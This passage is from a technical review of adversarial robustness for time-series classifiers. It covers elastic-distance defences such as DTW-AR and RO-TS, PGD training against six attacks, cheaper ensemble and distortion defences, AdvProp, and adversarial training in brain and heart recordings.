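| Heartbeat | 70 | 75 | 72 | 20 | 96 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 86 | 80 | 52 | 92 |

Clean accuracy held steady or rose by at most 5 points on all five datasets. The last column cannot be robust accuracy in the usual sense, which never exceeds clean accuracy. On Heartbeat, the defended network labelled 75% of the clean series correctly and 96% of the altered ones. On AtrialFibrillation, it labelled 42% and 82% correctly.

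The group's choice of test examples probably explains this. The main comparison used only examples that had fooled the original network, which had no adversarial training. Heartbeat has two classes, so when the original network is wrong, the other label is correct. A network trained on many such examples could learn to recognise traces of the attack and give the opposite of the original network's label. This is a form of the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described for FGSM. A new attack on the defended network would remove this advantage.

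The random warps are a better test of the DTW-AR network because it had not trained on them. Its accuracy fell 3 to 6 points below its clean accuracy, while the networks trained on random warps lost 0 to 3 points. A network that had learned to ignore small warps should have lost almost nothing. The random warps may have been larger than the DTW-AR ones, but they were not chosen to lower accuracy.

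The group's charts show that FGSM and PGD examples fooled the DTW-AR networks on almost none of the datasets. The group again reused examples that had fooled the undefended network instead of generating new attacks against the DTW-AR networks.

When α₂ was zero in every training example, the network resisted FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples as well as before but failed on some DTW-AR attacks. Keeping α₂ above zero throughout, which excluded examples close to the original in Euclidean distance, gave the worst results. Training on both kinds worked best. Even within one framework, the network learned to handle the region its training examples came from and did less well elsewhere.

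*Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning* attributes different strengths to the two frameworks and describes TSA-STAT as too complex for perturbations that shift a series in time. Neither paper tests a network trained with one framework against attacks from the other.

### RO-TS: a distance penalty inside training

The first two frameworks produce examples that a trainer then adds to the data. The third, RO-TS (robust training for time series), builds the new distance into the training problem. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, presented it at the AAAI conference that year. They start from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues and replace the hard budget with a penalty:

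min over w of the average, over training series i, of [ max over aᵢ of ( L(f(xᵢ + aᵢ, w), yᵢ) − λ·d(xᵢ, xᵢ + aᵢ) ) ]

Here w denotes the network's weights and aᵢ the change to series i. The attacker may make any change but incurs a penalty of λ per unit of distance d. A change helps the attacker only if it raises the loss by more than the penalty, so a smaller λ produces larger perturbations.

For d they use a distance based on the global alignment kernel (GAK). DTW keeps only the cheapest alignment between two series. GAK takes every possible alignment π, with total cost d_π, and adds them up so that cheap ones count most:

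k(x, x′) = Σ exp(−d_π(x, x′)/ν), over all alignments π

The distance is then D_GAK = −ν·log k. Take the series (0, 1) and (1, 1), with absolute differences as costs. There are three alignments, which cost 1, 1 and 2, so the DTW distance is 1. With ν = 1 the kernel is 0.87 and D_GAK is 0.14. With ν = 0.1, D_GAK is 0.93. The smaller ν is, the more the cheapest alignment dominates and the closer the result comes to DTW. Belkhouja and colleagues prove a bound on the gap:

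0 ≤ D_DTW − D_GAK ≤ ν·log(number of alignments)

GAK is differentiable wherever the step costs are, so a gradient attack can use it. DTW is not, because a tiny change in a series can switch the best alignment from one path to another.

The bound is looser for long series because the number of alignments grows very quickly with length. Two series of 10 steps have 1,462,563 alignments, and two of 85 steps have more than 10⁶⁰. The group set ν from the typical distances in the training data rather than close to zero, so the distance in the experiments may have behaved quite differently from DTW.

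### SCAGDA: sampling the alignments

Computing D_GAK exactly takes on the order of T² operations per channel, again because of the grid, and training repeats this at every step. Sampling a few alignments would take less computation, but the attack needs the gradient of log k, which is the gradient of k divided by k. A random sample gives an estimate of k that is right on average, but dividing by that estimate introduces a bias. If the true k is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the average of 1 divided by the estimate is 1.33 instead of 1.

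The group's algorithm, stochastic compositional alternating gradient descent ascent (SCAGDA), reduces the error by averaging over time. It keeps a perturbation aᵢ and a running estimate ωᵢ of the kernel for each training series, both starting at zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a small batch of training series.
2. Compute the loss on the altered series xᵢ + aᵢ and update the network's weights to reduce it.
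3. For each series in the batch, draw a random set of alignments and add up exp(−d_π/ν) over them.
4. Blend the new sum into the running estimate: ωᵢ ← (1 − β)·ωᵢ + β·(new sum), where β is between 0 and 1.
5. With the updated weights, move aᵢ a small step in the direction that raises the loss minus the distance penalty. The distance gradient uses ωᵢ in place of the exact kernel.

With a constant number of sampled alignments, the computation needed for the distance grows in proportion to T instead of T². For a series of 144 steps, the longest in the experiments, the grid has 20,736 cells, while a single alignment matches at most 287 pairs.

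SCAGDA also needs less computation for the attack than PGD training, because it takes a single step and stores the result for the next time the series comes up. The stored examples therefore keep changing with the network, unlike those of Rathore and colleagues, but they may be out of date for the current network. The group ran at most 500 iterations with batches of 10 to 25 series. If an iteration is one batch, as in their algorithm, each of the 500 training series in ECG5000 received at most 25 attack steps during training.

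Belkhouja and colleagues prove that SCAGDA gets within a given error of the best worst-case loss after a number of iterations that grows with the inverse square of that error. Its running estimate of the kernel becomes accurate over these iterations. The proof assumes that the gradient is large whenever the loss is far from its optimum, for both the trainer and the attacker. Deep networks do not satisfy this assumption in general, so the theorem supports the algorithm's design but does not guarantee that it will train a robust network.

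The group says it sampled 15% of all alignments and that larger samples did not help. But for MoteStrain, whose series have 85 steps, 15% of all alignments would be far more than any computer could process, so the figure must refer to some smaller pool. The paper doesn't define that pool, which makes the actual time saving hard to judge. The group did time a version that used 5% of the alignments against exact GAK on ERing, and the difference between their gradients shrank as training went on.

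### How RO-TS compared with other defences

The experiments cover nine datasets from the UCR collection and its multichannel counterpart, with between 1 and 28 channels. Three of them are ECG200, ECG5000 and MoteStrain. Belkhouja and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with RO-TS and compared it with three alternatives:

- adversarial training on FGSM or PGD examples, with ε below 1
- RO-TS with the L2 distance in place of GAK
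- stability training, which adds a small term that penalises the network when random noise changes its output

They then measured accuracy under FGSM, PGD and Gaussian noise of increasting strength, repeating each experiment ten times. The results are plotted as curves, without exact accuracies. The group reports that RO-TS was significantly more accurate than FGSM and PGD training in most cases. On MoteStrain, its accuracy stayed steady as the noise grew, while the others' fell. It also beat stability training on most datasets, although that baseline used its original settings for images, with a weight of only 0.01 on the stability term and noise with a standard deviation of 0.04.

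The comparison with PGD training needs explaining, since PGD training should be hard to beat on PGD attacks of the same kind. The group describes adversarial training as a way to augment the data. If its baseline used examples computed once in advance, as in two of the earlier experiments, RO-TS had the advantage of updating its perturbations throughout training, which would have nothing to do with GAK.

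The version of RO-TS with L2 avoids this problem because it uses the same training procedure. GAK did clearly better on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, and the two were about equal on SyntheticControl and ArticularyWR. This is the best evidence in the three papers that an elastic distance helps. However, the group reports using the same λ in all experiments, while GAK and L2 give very different values for the same change. The L2 attacker may therefore have faced a much weaker or much stronger penalty. Tuning λ separately for each distance would have made the test fairer.

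The text gives no clean accuracies for RO-TS, so they cannot be compared with the gains the group reported for TSA-STAT and DTW-AR. The choice of test attacks is also odd, because FGSM and PGD stay within the norm budgets that the group considers unsuitable, and Gaussian noise does not warp a series in time. The experiments did not test shifted or stretched series, which GAK is supposed to handle better than L2.

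### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have taken up the argument against L2 and similar norms more than the defences. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data (2023)* also rejects these norms for time series and uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how much value must be moved along the time axis, and how far, to turn one series into the other. Moving a spike fifty steps counts as fifty times the change of moving it one step, so unlike DTW, this distance is sensitive to timing. *Fortifying Time Series (2026)* uses DTW as the threat measure for a certified defence, but for anomaly detection, and leaves classification to future work.

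*TSFool* uses ordinary distances to judge whether an altered series still resembles its own class. Its Camouflage Coefficient is the series' distance from the centre of its own class divided by its distance from the centre of the class the network wrongly chose, with each distance first scaled by the typical spread of that class. If the scaled distances are 0.75 and 2, the coefficient is 0.375, and the series still looks like a member of its own class. A value above 1 means the series lies nearer the wrong class, so the network's answer may be reasonable. A trainer could use such a check to discard doubtful examples, whichever distance the attack used.

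Norm budgets are still the usual choice. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification (2024)* compares attacks by their average L2 distance on all 128 UCR datasets, and Baronov and colleagues (2026) describe an attack as a search within an ε-ball around the original series.

No other group appears to have published a test of a classifier trained with TSA-STAT, DTW-AR or RO-TS. Independent tests matter more than usual here because the same researchers designed the attacks, the defences and the comparisons, and Han notes that adversarial training often resists unseen attacks poorly. The code for all three methods is public, so others could run PGD and a warping attack directly against the defended networks. They would also need to fix the DTW size of every test example in advance, which would settle whether accuracy on DTW-AR examples remains high.

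## PGD training against six attacks and cheaper defences

Siddiqui and colleagues tested their PGD-trained networks against five attacks on a single dataset. Han used six attacks and tested one of two architectures on the whole UCR archive. PGD training raised accuracy under every attack, but the main network still misclassified between 42% and 49% of the altered series and took 22 times as long to train. An average of six networks, each of which distorts its input differently, did slightly better with less than a third of that training time. Most of its advantage came from higher accuracy on unaltered series.

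### Attack and training settings

Han trained InceptionTime on all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, and the 18-layer residual network ResNet18 on two datasets from each of the archive's categories. No attack could change a value by more than 0.1. FGSM took one step of that size, while BIM and PGD took 1,000 steps of 0.0005. The other three attacks were the Gradient Method, Carlini–Wagner and SWAP.

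Two of these settings are unusual. PGD normally starts anywhere inside the budget, but Han's started within 0.001 of the unaltered series, which makes it almost the same attack as BIM. For Carlini–Wagner, Han set c to 0.00001. In the original attack, c weights the classification term, and a value this small would make the attack very weak. Han's version cut accuracy almost in half, so its c probably weights the size of the noise instead.

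Han trained the defended models on the clean series and PGD examples made in 40 steps. The training times suggest that Han recomputed these examples throughout training, because stored examples would have added far less time. The paper does not give the step size. If it was 0.0005, as in the tests, the training attack could move a value by only about 0.02, a fifth as far as the test attacks could. That alone might explain the modest gains.

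### What PGD training gained

All figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over datasets.

| Test series | InceptionTime, undefended | InceptionTime, PGD-trained | Change | ResNet18, undefended | ResNet18, PGD-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.3 | 80.7 | −1.6 | 80.7 | 80.0 | −0.7 |
| FGSM | 48.6 | 57.9 | +9.3 | 50.0 | 64.8 | +14.8 |
| BIM | 45.3 | 57.7 | +12.4 | 49.2 | 64.2 | +15.0 |
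| Gradient Method | 47.8 | 55.6 | +7.8 | 49.1 | 64.1 | +15.0 |
| SWAP | 46.3 | 50.9 | +4.6 | 59.2 | 73.6 | +14.4 |
| PGD | 43.7 | 53.8 | +10.1 | 49.5 | 64.3 | +14.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 44.6 | 52.0 | +7.4 | 48.9 | 63.8 | +14.9 |

The attacks lowered accuracy by 36 points on average for the undefended InceptionTime and by 26 for the PGD-trained one, so the training prevented a little over a quarter of the drop. With ResNet18 it prevented about half. The results for the two networks come from different datasets, so this difference may have little to do with their architecture.

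On InceptionTime, PGD training worked best against attacks that resemble PGD. It raised accuracy by an average of 10.6 points under FGSM, BIM and PGD, which use only the sign of the gradient, and by 6.6 points under the other three attacks, which also use the gradient's size. SWAP was the fourth most damaging attack on the undefended network but the most damaging on the defended network.

This ranking is somewhat uncertain. Accuracy on the defended network differed by 3.9 points between BIM and PGD, even though the two attacks were nearly the same, so differences of that size may come from implementation details. On ResNet18, the gains were almost identical for all six attacks.

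### Why SWAP may be harder to train against

If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the network's top two classes, Dong and colleagues set SWAP's targets as follows:

target for the top class = γ · (p₁ + p₂)

target for the runner-up = (1 − γ) · (p₁ + p₂)

They used γ = 0.48, which puts the runner-up just ahead. Values between 0.40 and 0.49 worked well, but at γ = 0.5 the attack rarely succeeded because the target lay exactly on the decision boundary. Han used a gap of 0.02 between the two targets. Gradient descent then adjusts the noise until the network's output is close to the targets, and the noise is clipped at 0.1 after each step.

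SWAP often needs little noise because it requires only a small change in the network's output. On one series from the Beef dataset, it fooled the network with noise of L2 norm 0.09, while the Gradient Method needed 1.36. SWAP's altered series can therefore lie well inside the budget, whereas sign attacks push many values to the limit. PGD training mostly uses examples with many values at the limit, and the FGSM experiments showed that a network can classify series correctly at the edge of the budget but misclassify ones closer to the original.

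Other defences also seem to weaken SWAP less than PGD. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* reports attacks on five architectures with and without a layer that adds white noise to the input. On InceptionTime, the noise layer cut PGD's success rate from 64.8% to 54.0% and SWAP's from 73.6% to 66.5%. SWAP's success rate also fell less than PGD's on three of the other four networks. When the layer smoothed the input instead, SWAP's rate again fell less than PGD's on InceptionTime and those three networks.

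SWAP ignores the correct label, so it can turn a wrong prediction into a right one, which may explain why it performed poorly against the undefended ResNet18. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided this problem. On a two-class dataset with 80% clean accuracy, a SWAP attack that changed every prediction would still leave 20% accuracy, whereas PGD computed from the correct labels could reduce it to zero. Han does not say whether the tests excluded series that the network had already misclassified.

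### The cost of 40 attack steps

On the archive, PGD training took 22 times as long as training without a defence for InceptionTime (1,725,338 units of time against 78,252) and 38 times as long for ResNet18 (220,922 against 5,751). The unit is probably seconds, in which case InceptionTime needed about 22 hours without the defence and 20 days with it, on a single graphics card.

Counting passes through the network gives a similar figure. Ordinary training makes one forward and backward pass per series. PGD training makes 40 to build the altered series and two more to learn from both versions, 42 in total. InceptionTime's factor of 22 is lower, perhaps because work that doesn't depend on the number of attack steps, such as loading data, took up a larger share of its training time.

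The training time is much less daunting for someone who needs only one classifier. Spread over 128 datasets, 20 days is under four hours per dataset, compared with ten minutes for ordinary training, although the largest datasets take far longer than the average. Once trained, the defended network runs no slower than an undefended one. Han did not test the obvious way to shorten training, Wong and colleagues' method of using one-step examples from a random starting point.

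### Distorted inputs and an average of six networks

Han's cheaper defences place a layer in front of the classifier that distorts each series, during both training and use. There are five versions:

- Jitter adds a random number between −1 and 1 to each value with a probability of 75%.
- RandomZero sets each value to zero with a probability of 50%.
- SegmentZero sets randomly chosen stretches of the series to zero, up to a quarter of it in total.
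- Gaussian Noise adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.
- Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours.

The first four draw new random numbers every time the network sees a series, while smoothing always gives the same result. Each version increased InceptionTime's training time by 6% to 14% and lowered its clean accuracy, from 82.3% to 81.3% with smoothing and to between 75.2% and 77.9% with the others. *Correlation Analysis* also found that smoothing reduced clean accuracy less than noise did. Han does not report robust accuracy for any of the five versions on its own.

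Han argues that randomness helps because the attacker's gradient no longer matches the network that classifies the altered series. Suppose adding one unit to either of two values raises the loss by 1, so an attack that adds one unit to both raises it by 2. If RandomZero sets the second value to zero when the attacker computes the gradient, the attack changes only the first. If it then sets the first value to zero when the network classifies the series, the attack has no effect. An attacker can counter this by averaging gradients over many random draws, but Han reports no attack designed to do so.

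One combined defence, which Han calls Shuffle Defence, uses a single network and picks one of the five distortions, or none, on every pass. The other, Average Defence, trains six networks separately, one for each option, and averages their outputs. Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. If each network's output has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

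σ² · (1/6 + 5ρ/6)

With ρ = 0.5, this is 58% of the variance of one network. Six identical networks would gain nothing.

The table compares these defences and defensive distillation with PGD training on InceptionTime (accuracies in per cent).

| Test series | PGD training | Random choice | Distillation | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.7 | 62.1 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| FGSM | 57.9 | 58.9 | 48.0 | 62.9 |
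| BIM | 57.7 | 53.9 | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| Gradient Method | 55.6 | 54.2 | 57.9 | 56.1 |
| SWAP | 50.9 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 58.1 |
| PGD | 53.8 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 55.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 52.0 | 53.2 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| Training time (undefended = 1) | 22.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

The random-choice network beats PGD training on four of the six attacks, but it misclassifies 38% of unaltered series, so few people would want to use it. The average of six beats PGD training on every attack except BIM and has the highest clean accuracy in the table, while taking 29% of PGD's training time. With ResNet18, it beats PGD training on all six attacks, has a clean accuracy of 85.6% compared with PGD's 80.0%, and takes 16% of the training time.

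This lead comes mostly from the average's higher accuracy on clean series. On InceptionTime, the average was 3.2 points more accurate than the PGD-trained network on clean series and a mean of 2.8 points more accurate on attacked ones. The attacks lowered the accuracy of both by about 26 points. On ResNet18, they lowered the average's accuracy by 16 points and the PGD-trained network's by 14. An average of PGD-trained networks might combine the benefits of both methods, but Han did not try one. Han also reports no result for an average of six networks trained without distortions, which would show how much the distortions contribute. Classifying a series with the average takes six times as much computation as with a single network, and Han's time comparison leaves this out.

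### One network in place of several

In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided separate training runs by building an ensemble from a single network. They trained it on noisy series with a random 10% of the values set to zero. To classify a series, they added random noise, made five copies with different values set to zero, and averaged the network's outputs. They repeated this for 1,000 draws of noise and chose the most frequent label. Voting over noisy copies, called randomized smoothing, gives a provable lower bound on the L2 change needed to alter the label.

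Training the self-ensemble took about a fifth as long as training five separate networks. On ChlorineConcentration, PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25 changed 98% of an undefended network's predictions. It changed 55% for one smoothed network, 35% for five and 24% for the self-ensemble. However, this budget is small for a series of 166 steps, since Han's limit of 0.1 per step allows an L2 change of about 1.3. With a budget of 1, the attack changed 84% of the self-ensemble's predictions.

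The noise also reduced clean accuracy. At the noise level in this test, the self-ensemble classified 58.5% of the clean series correctly, while a single network trained with a quarter of the noise classified 82.1% correctly. On CricketX, a more robust dataset, the self-ensemble was no better than one smoothed network at the larger budgets.

### Distillation and altered scores

In defensive distillation, the first network (the teacher) turns its scores z into probabilities with a temperature T, and the second (the student) learns from them:

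pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

When two classes have scores of 5 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 10, the temperature Han used. In the original method, the student also trains at the high temperature but classifies at T = 1, which pushes its probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient of the loss almost vanishes.

This would explain Han's results on InceptionTime. Distillation was about as good as the average of six against the Gradient Method, SWAP and Carlini–Wagner, which move less when the gradient is small. It hardly helped against FGSM, BIM and PGD, whose steps don't depend on the gradient's size. But on ResNet18, distillation left the network less accurate than no defence under four of the attacks, including the Gradient Method and Carlini–Wagner. Carlini and Wagner had defeated distillation on every image they tried, so it probably did well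 against Han's version of their attack on InceptionTime because that version was weak.

*Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification* (2024) describes a defence that requires no retraining. It alters the probabilities the classifier returns to mislead an attacker who sees only these probabilities. The defence divides the margin between the top two classes into intervals of 0.05 and reverses the order of the values within each. If a change to the series lowers the true margin from 0.44 to 0.41, the attacker sees it rise from 0.41 to 0.44 and discards a change that was working.

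The predicted label stays the same, so clean accuracy is unaffected. On four UCR datasets, the defence stopped up to 91.24% of otherwise successful attacks by a random-search method from the same paper. It does not protect against an attacker who has the network's gradients or who transfers examples from another model.

### Cheaper training examples

Another way to save time is to keep adversarial training but make the examples with less computation. Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar (2019), in *Improving Robustness of time series classifier with Neural ODE guided gradient based data augmentation*, did this before most of the experiments described so far. They trained a small network to estimate the slope of a series at each time step, and used the slope to decide how far to move each value:

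x′ₜ = xₜ + sign(gₜ) · min( |slopeₜ|, 0.33 )

gₜ is the classifier's gradient at step t. The direction of the change is the same as in FGSM, but the change is large only where the series is already steep. The method needs one gradient per series, and Sarkar and colleagues added the perturbed series to the training set before training.

They also tried versions that need no access to the classifier, one of which simply adds the slope, up to the same limit. A control kept the size of each change but chose its sign at random. Two extra techniques altered the weaker frequencies of a series and added a loss that makes the network represent a series and its altered copy similarly. These are the average accuracies over their eight UCR datasets, in per cent:

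| Training data | Clean | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original series only | 76.5 | 20.8 | 11.2 |
| Plus slope examples, no classifier access | 77.0 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| Plus slope-sized changes, random signs | 75.0 | 32.8 | 22.5 |
| Plus slope-sized changes, gradient signs | 77.6 | 57.2 | 45.0 |
| Gradient signs with both extra techniques | 77.3 | 63.3 | 52.5 |

The control shows that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. The gains of 34 to 43 points with gradient signs are much better than Han's, but they come from an easier test, so the two can't be compared directly. Sarkar and colleagues used the altered series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had published, which target the original networks and not the retrained ones, so their results show resistance to transferred noise.

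A trained generator could reduce the cost of each example further. Karim and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that their attack network could produce altered series at a nearly constant cost, even on small portable devices, but it still needed a gradient from an imitation of the classifier for each series. GENADA, which Baronov and colleagues published in August 2026, removes that step. A generator network G learns to fool a frozen classifier, and the noise for a new series is

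δ = ε · sign( G(x) )

During training, the smoother function tanh replaces the sign function so that gradients can pass through. One forward pass through G then takes the place of a many-step attack.

Baronov and colleagues tested GENADA on three two-class UCR datasets and three types of classifier, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4. Averaged over the nine combinations, GENADA changed 71% of predictions, compared with 80% for a ten-step iterative FGSM and 48% for ordinary FGSM. The GENADA figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of several generators for each combination.

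They did not use GENADA for adversarial training. The classifier changes at every training step, so a generator trained once would soon be out of date, like the stored examples of Rathore and colleagues. Updating the generator once per batch would take one more pass through the classifier and a few through the generator, still far fewer than PGD's 40. But GENADA's noise moves every value by exactly ε, as FGSM's does, so a classifier trained on it might have the same blind spots inside the budget. Small training sets are also a problem. When Baronov and colleagues trained generators to copy stored iterative-FGSM noise, the best nearly matched the original attack on Strawberry, which has 613 training series, but the weaker ones did much worse on GunPoint, which has 50.

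## Adversarial examples used to raise clean accuracy

In most of the experiments so far, any change in clean accuracy was a side effect of training for robustness. Some researchers instead use adversarial examples as extra training data to raise accuracy on ordinary inputs, much as image researchers add cropped or rotated copies of photographs. This has improved accuracy for large image networks and for some brain and heart recordings, but a test on 85 UCR datasets showed no significant gain.

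### AdvProp: separate normalisation for altered images

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) started from the known drop in clean accuracy after adversarial training. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image network, classified 78.2% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly when they trained it on PGD examples alone, against 81.7% after ordinary training. They suspected that altered images produce different statistics inside the network and that its batch normalisation layers handle a mixture of altered and unaltered images badly.

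Batch normalisation takes each internal feature, subtracts its mean over the current training batch, and divides the result by its standard deviation over that batch. It also keeps running averages of both, which the network uses after training.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. After batch normalization, the clean images have a mean of −0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.71, instead of the intended 0 and 1. The altered images have a mean of 0.71 and the same standard deviation.

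The remedy, AdvProp, gives the network a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack the network with the auxiliary layers switched in, which gives an altered copy of the batch.
2. Pass the clean batch through the network with the main normalisation layers and compute its loss.
3. Pass the altered batch through the same network with the auxiliary layers and compute its loss.
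4. Add the two losses and update the weights, which both batches share apart from the normalisation layers.

The auxiliary layers are needed only during training. The deployed network classifies with the main layers, so it is the same size as an ordinary one.

Training ResNet-50 on a mix of clean and adversarial images with a single set of normalisation layers lowered its clean accuracy by 3.2 points from 76.7%, while AdvProp, which adds auxiliary normalisation layers, raised it by 0.4. On the deeper ResNet-200, which started at 79.3%, the single set lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and AdvProp raised it by 0.8. AdvProp's gains were largest on large networks, and EfficientNet-B7 rose from 84.5% to 85.2%. The auxiliary layers added little on EfficientNet-B7, since plain adversarial training with the same weak attack already reached 85.1%.

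The best attack strength also depended on network size. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest, reached 77.3% accuracy with ordinary training. AdvProp raised this to 77.6% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 1 (on a scale of 0 to 255), but lowered it to 77.1% when the limit was 4. The larger B7 did slightly better with a limit of 4.

AdvProp with a five-step attack takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting training to 15 epochs to compensate severely reduced accuracy.

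### AdvProp on 85 UCR datasets

Ismail Fawaz implemented AdvProp for time series in the 2020 thesis and tested it on the 85 datasets of the earlier UCR archive, using each dataset's standard train/test split. The network was the ResNet that the FGSM and BIM attacks had fooled.

AdvProp was significantly more accurate on unaltered series than plain adversarial training, but not significantly more accurate than ordinary training. On time series, its separate layers prevented a loss of accuracy but did not produce the gain that Xie and colleagues saw on ImageNet.

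Ismail Fawaz calls these results preliminary and presents them as charts. The text gives no p-value for either comparison and does not name the test. Elsewhere the chapter uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the datasets by how much two methods differ and checks whether the gains and losses balance. Even with this overall result, there could be real gains on a few of the 85 datasets.

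The perturbations may have been too large. The thesis uses ε = 0.1 for its attacks, which is a tenth of a standard deviation on normalised series. The image experiments used limits of 1 to 4 per pixel, or only 0.02 to 0.07 standard deviations, since ImageNet pixel values have a standard deviation of about 57. If the thesis used the same ε for training as for its test attacks, its training examples were further from the clean data than those that helped on images. Its networks were also smaller than the EfficientNets that benefited most.

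Another experiment in the same chapter suggests a way to reduce the losses. The artificial series made by DTW averaging gave no significant gain on their own, but when Ismail Fawaz averaged the outputs of two ResNets, one trained with those series and one without, the improvement became significant (p < 0.0005), and the number of datasets on which accuracy fell dropped from 30 to 21. Some of that gain must come from ensembling alone, because the thesis also found that ensembles of identically trained ResNets beat single ones. The thesis does not report the same pairing for AdvProp.

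### Aligning brain recordings before the attack

A brain–computer interface uses a classifier to turn recordings of brain activity into commands, but the recorded signal changes from day to day. In *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, Chen, Wang and Wu (2024) removed part of that variation, then trained only on adversarial examples.

They used a method called Euclidean alignment. Each trial Xₙ is a table with one row per electrode and one column per time step. For the N trials of one session, the method computes

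R̄ = (1/N) · Σ Xₙ Xₙᵀ

X̃ₙ = R̄^(−1/2) · Xₙ

R̄ is the session's average covariance matrix, which holds each electrode's power and how strongly each pair of electrodes varies together. Multiplying the signals by its inverse square root gives every session the same average covariance, the identity matrix, and requires no labels. For example, if two uncorrelated electrodes have average powers of 4 and 1, the method halves the first signal and leaves the second unchanged. If the first electrode's power is 16 in the next session, perhaps because the cap sits differently, the method divides that signal by 4.

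An example with one feature shows why alignment and adversarial training might work together. Suppose trials of one class have a power of 1 and trials of the other have a power of 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the classes in the training session. If an attacker can change the power by 0.3, only thresholds between 1.3 and 1.7 still work, so adversarial training avoids thresholds close to 1 or 2. In a later session with 20% more power, the classes have powers of 1.2 and 2.4. A threshold of 1.1 now misclassifies the first class, while one between 1.3 and 1.7 still works. But if the power is four times as high, the classes have powers of 4 and 8, and every threshold from the training session fails until alignment rescales the data.

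Chen, Wang and Wu tested this on five datasets. In three of them (MI4, MI6 and MI2, named for their number of classes), 9 to 60 people imagined moving their hands, feet or tongue. The other two, P300 and ERP, record the brain's response to target and non-target stimuli. The researchers trained separate models for each person on earlier recordings and tested them on later ones, using three convolutional networks: EEGNet (1,676 parameters), ShallowCNN (57,804) and DeepCNN (94,079). The budgets for aligned data ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 of the signal's standard deviation, and up to 0.09 on ERP.

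The table shows EEGNet's clean accuracy, in percent, with ordinary training and with PGD training. Accuracy is averaged over the classes because targets are rare in two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary, not aligned | PGD 0.01, not aligned | Ordinary, aligned | PGD 0.01, aligned | PGD 0.03, aligned | PGD 0.05, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI4 | 60.8 | 56.0 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
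| MI6 | 29.5 | 28.4 | 32.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 38.3 |
| MI2 | 64.2 | 63.9 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| P300 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 69.2 |
| ERP | 85.0 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 86.2 |

Across 15 combinations of five datasets and three networks, PGD training at 0.01 without alignment lowered clean accuracy in nine and raised it by less than a point in six, with an average loss of about one point over all 15. With alignment, the same training raised clean accuracy in all 15, by 0.3 to 8.3 points and 2.4 on average. These figures use one fixed budget, so they do not depend on picking the best setting for each dataset afterwards.

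Larger budgets were less reliable. Chen, Wang and Wu write that adversarial training improved on alignment alone at every budget on the first four datasets in the table, but EEGNet on MI4 lost 2.3 points at a PGD budget of 0.05. The ERP results do not fully fit their explanation either, because alignment alone lowered accuracy there, while PGD training at 0.01 raised it slightly with or without alignment.

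Robustness improved together with clean accuracy. On aligned MI4 data, AutoAttack, which combines two forms of PGD with two other attacks, left the ordinary EEGNet with 34.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, while the network trained at that budget kept 58.7%. One of these attacks needs no gradients, so misleading gradients probably do not explain the gain. However, the attacks altered the series after alignment, where a change of 0.03 can correspond to a quite different change at the electrodes. Accuracies under attack with and without alignment are therefore not directly comparable.

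Aligning a test session with all its trials also requires waiting until the session ends. For live use, Chen, Wang and Wu updated R̄ with each new trial, and adversarial training still raised clean accuracy on MI4 and P300.

### Children's heart recordings

*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, from Boston Children's Hospital, is the largest study of this kind on ECGs. Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet to detect a weakly pumping heart from a 12-lead ECG. The labels came from ultrasound measurements of the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The training set held 124,265 ECGs from 49,158 patients, and the test set held 54,230 ECGs from another 21,068 patients. They also trained on a random 10% of the training set to imitate a smaller hospital.

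Their method creates adversarial examples with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal into a list of internal values and then reconstructs it. PGD changes those values, and the autoencoder converts the result back into an ECG, which tends to look more like a real recording than one that ordinary PGD has altered directly. The method attacks only the 30% of training ECGs about which the model is least certain, as measured by the entropy of its output probabilities. For two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

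The perturbations are probably small, because the attack takes 20 steps of 0.001 and so can move a value by at most 0.02. It also clips the total change at 0.5, but that limit would have no effect unless the search began far from the original ECG. The printed objective probably has a sign error, because it subtracts the similarity between the original and altered ECGs from a quantity the attack maximises, which rewards dissimilar signals.

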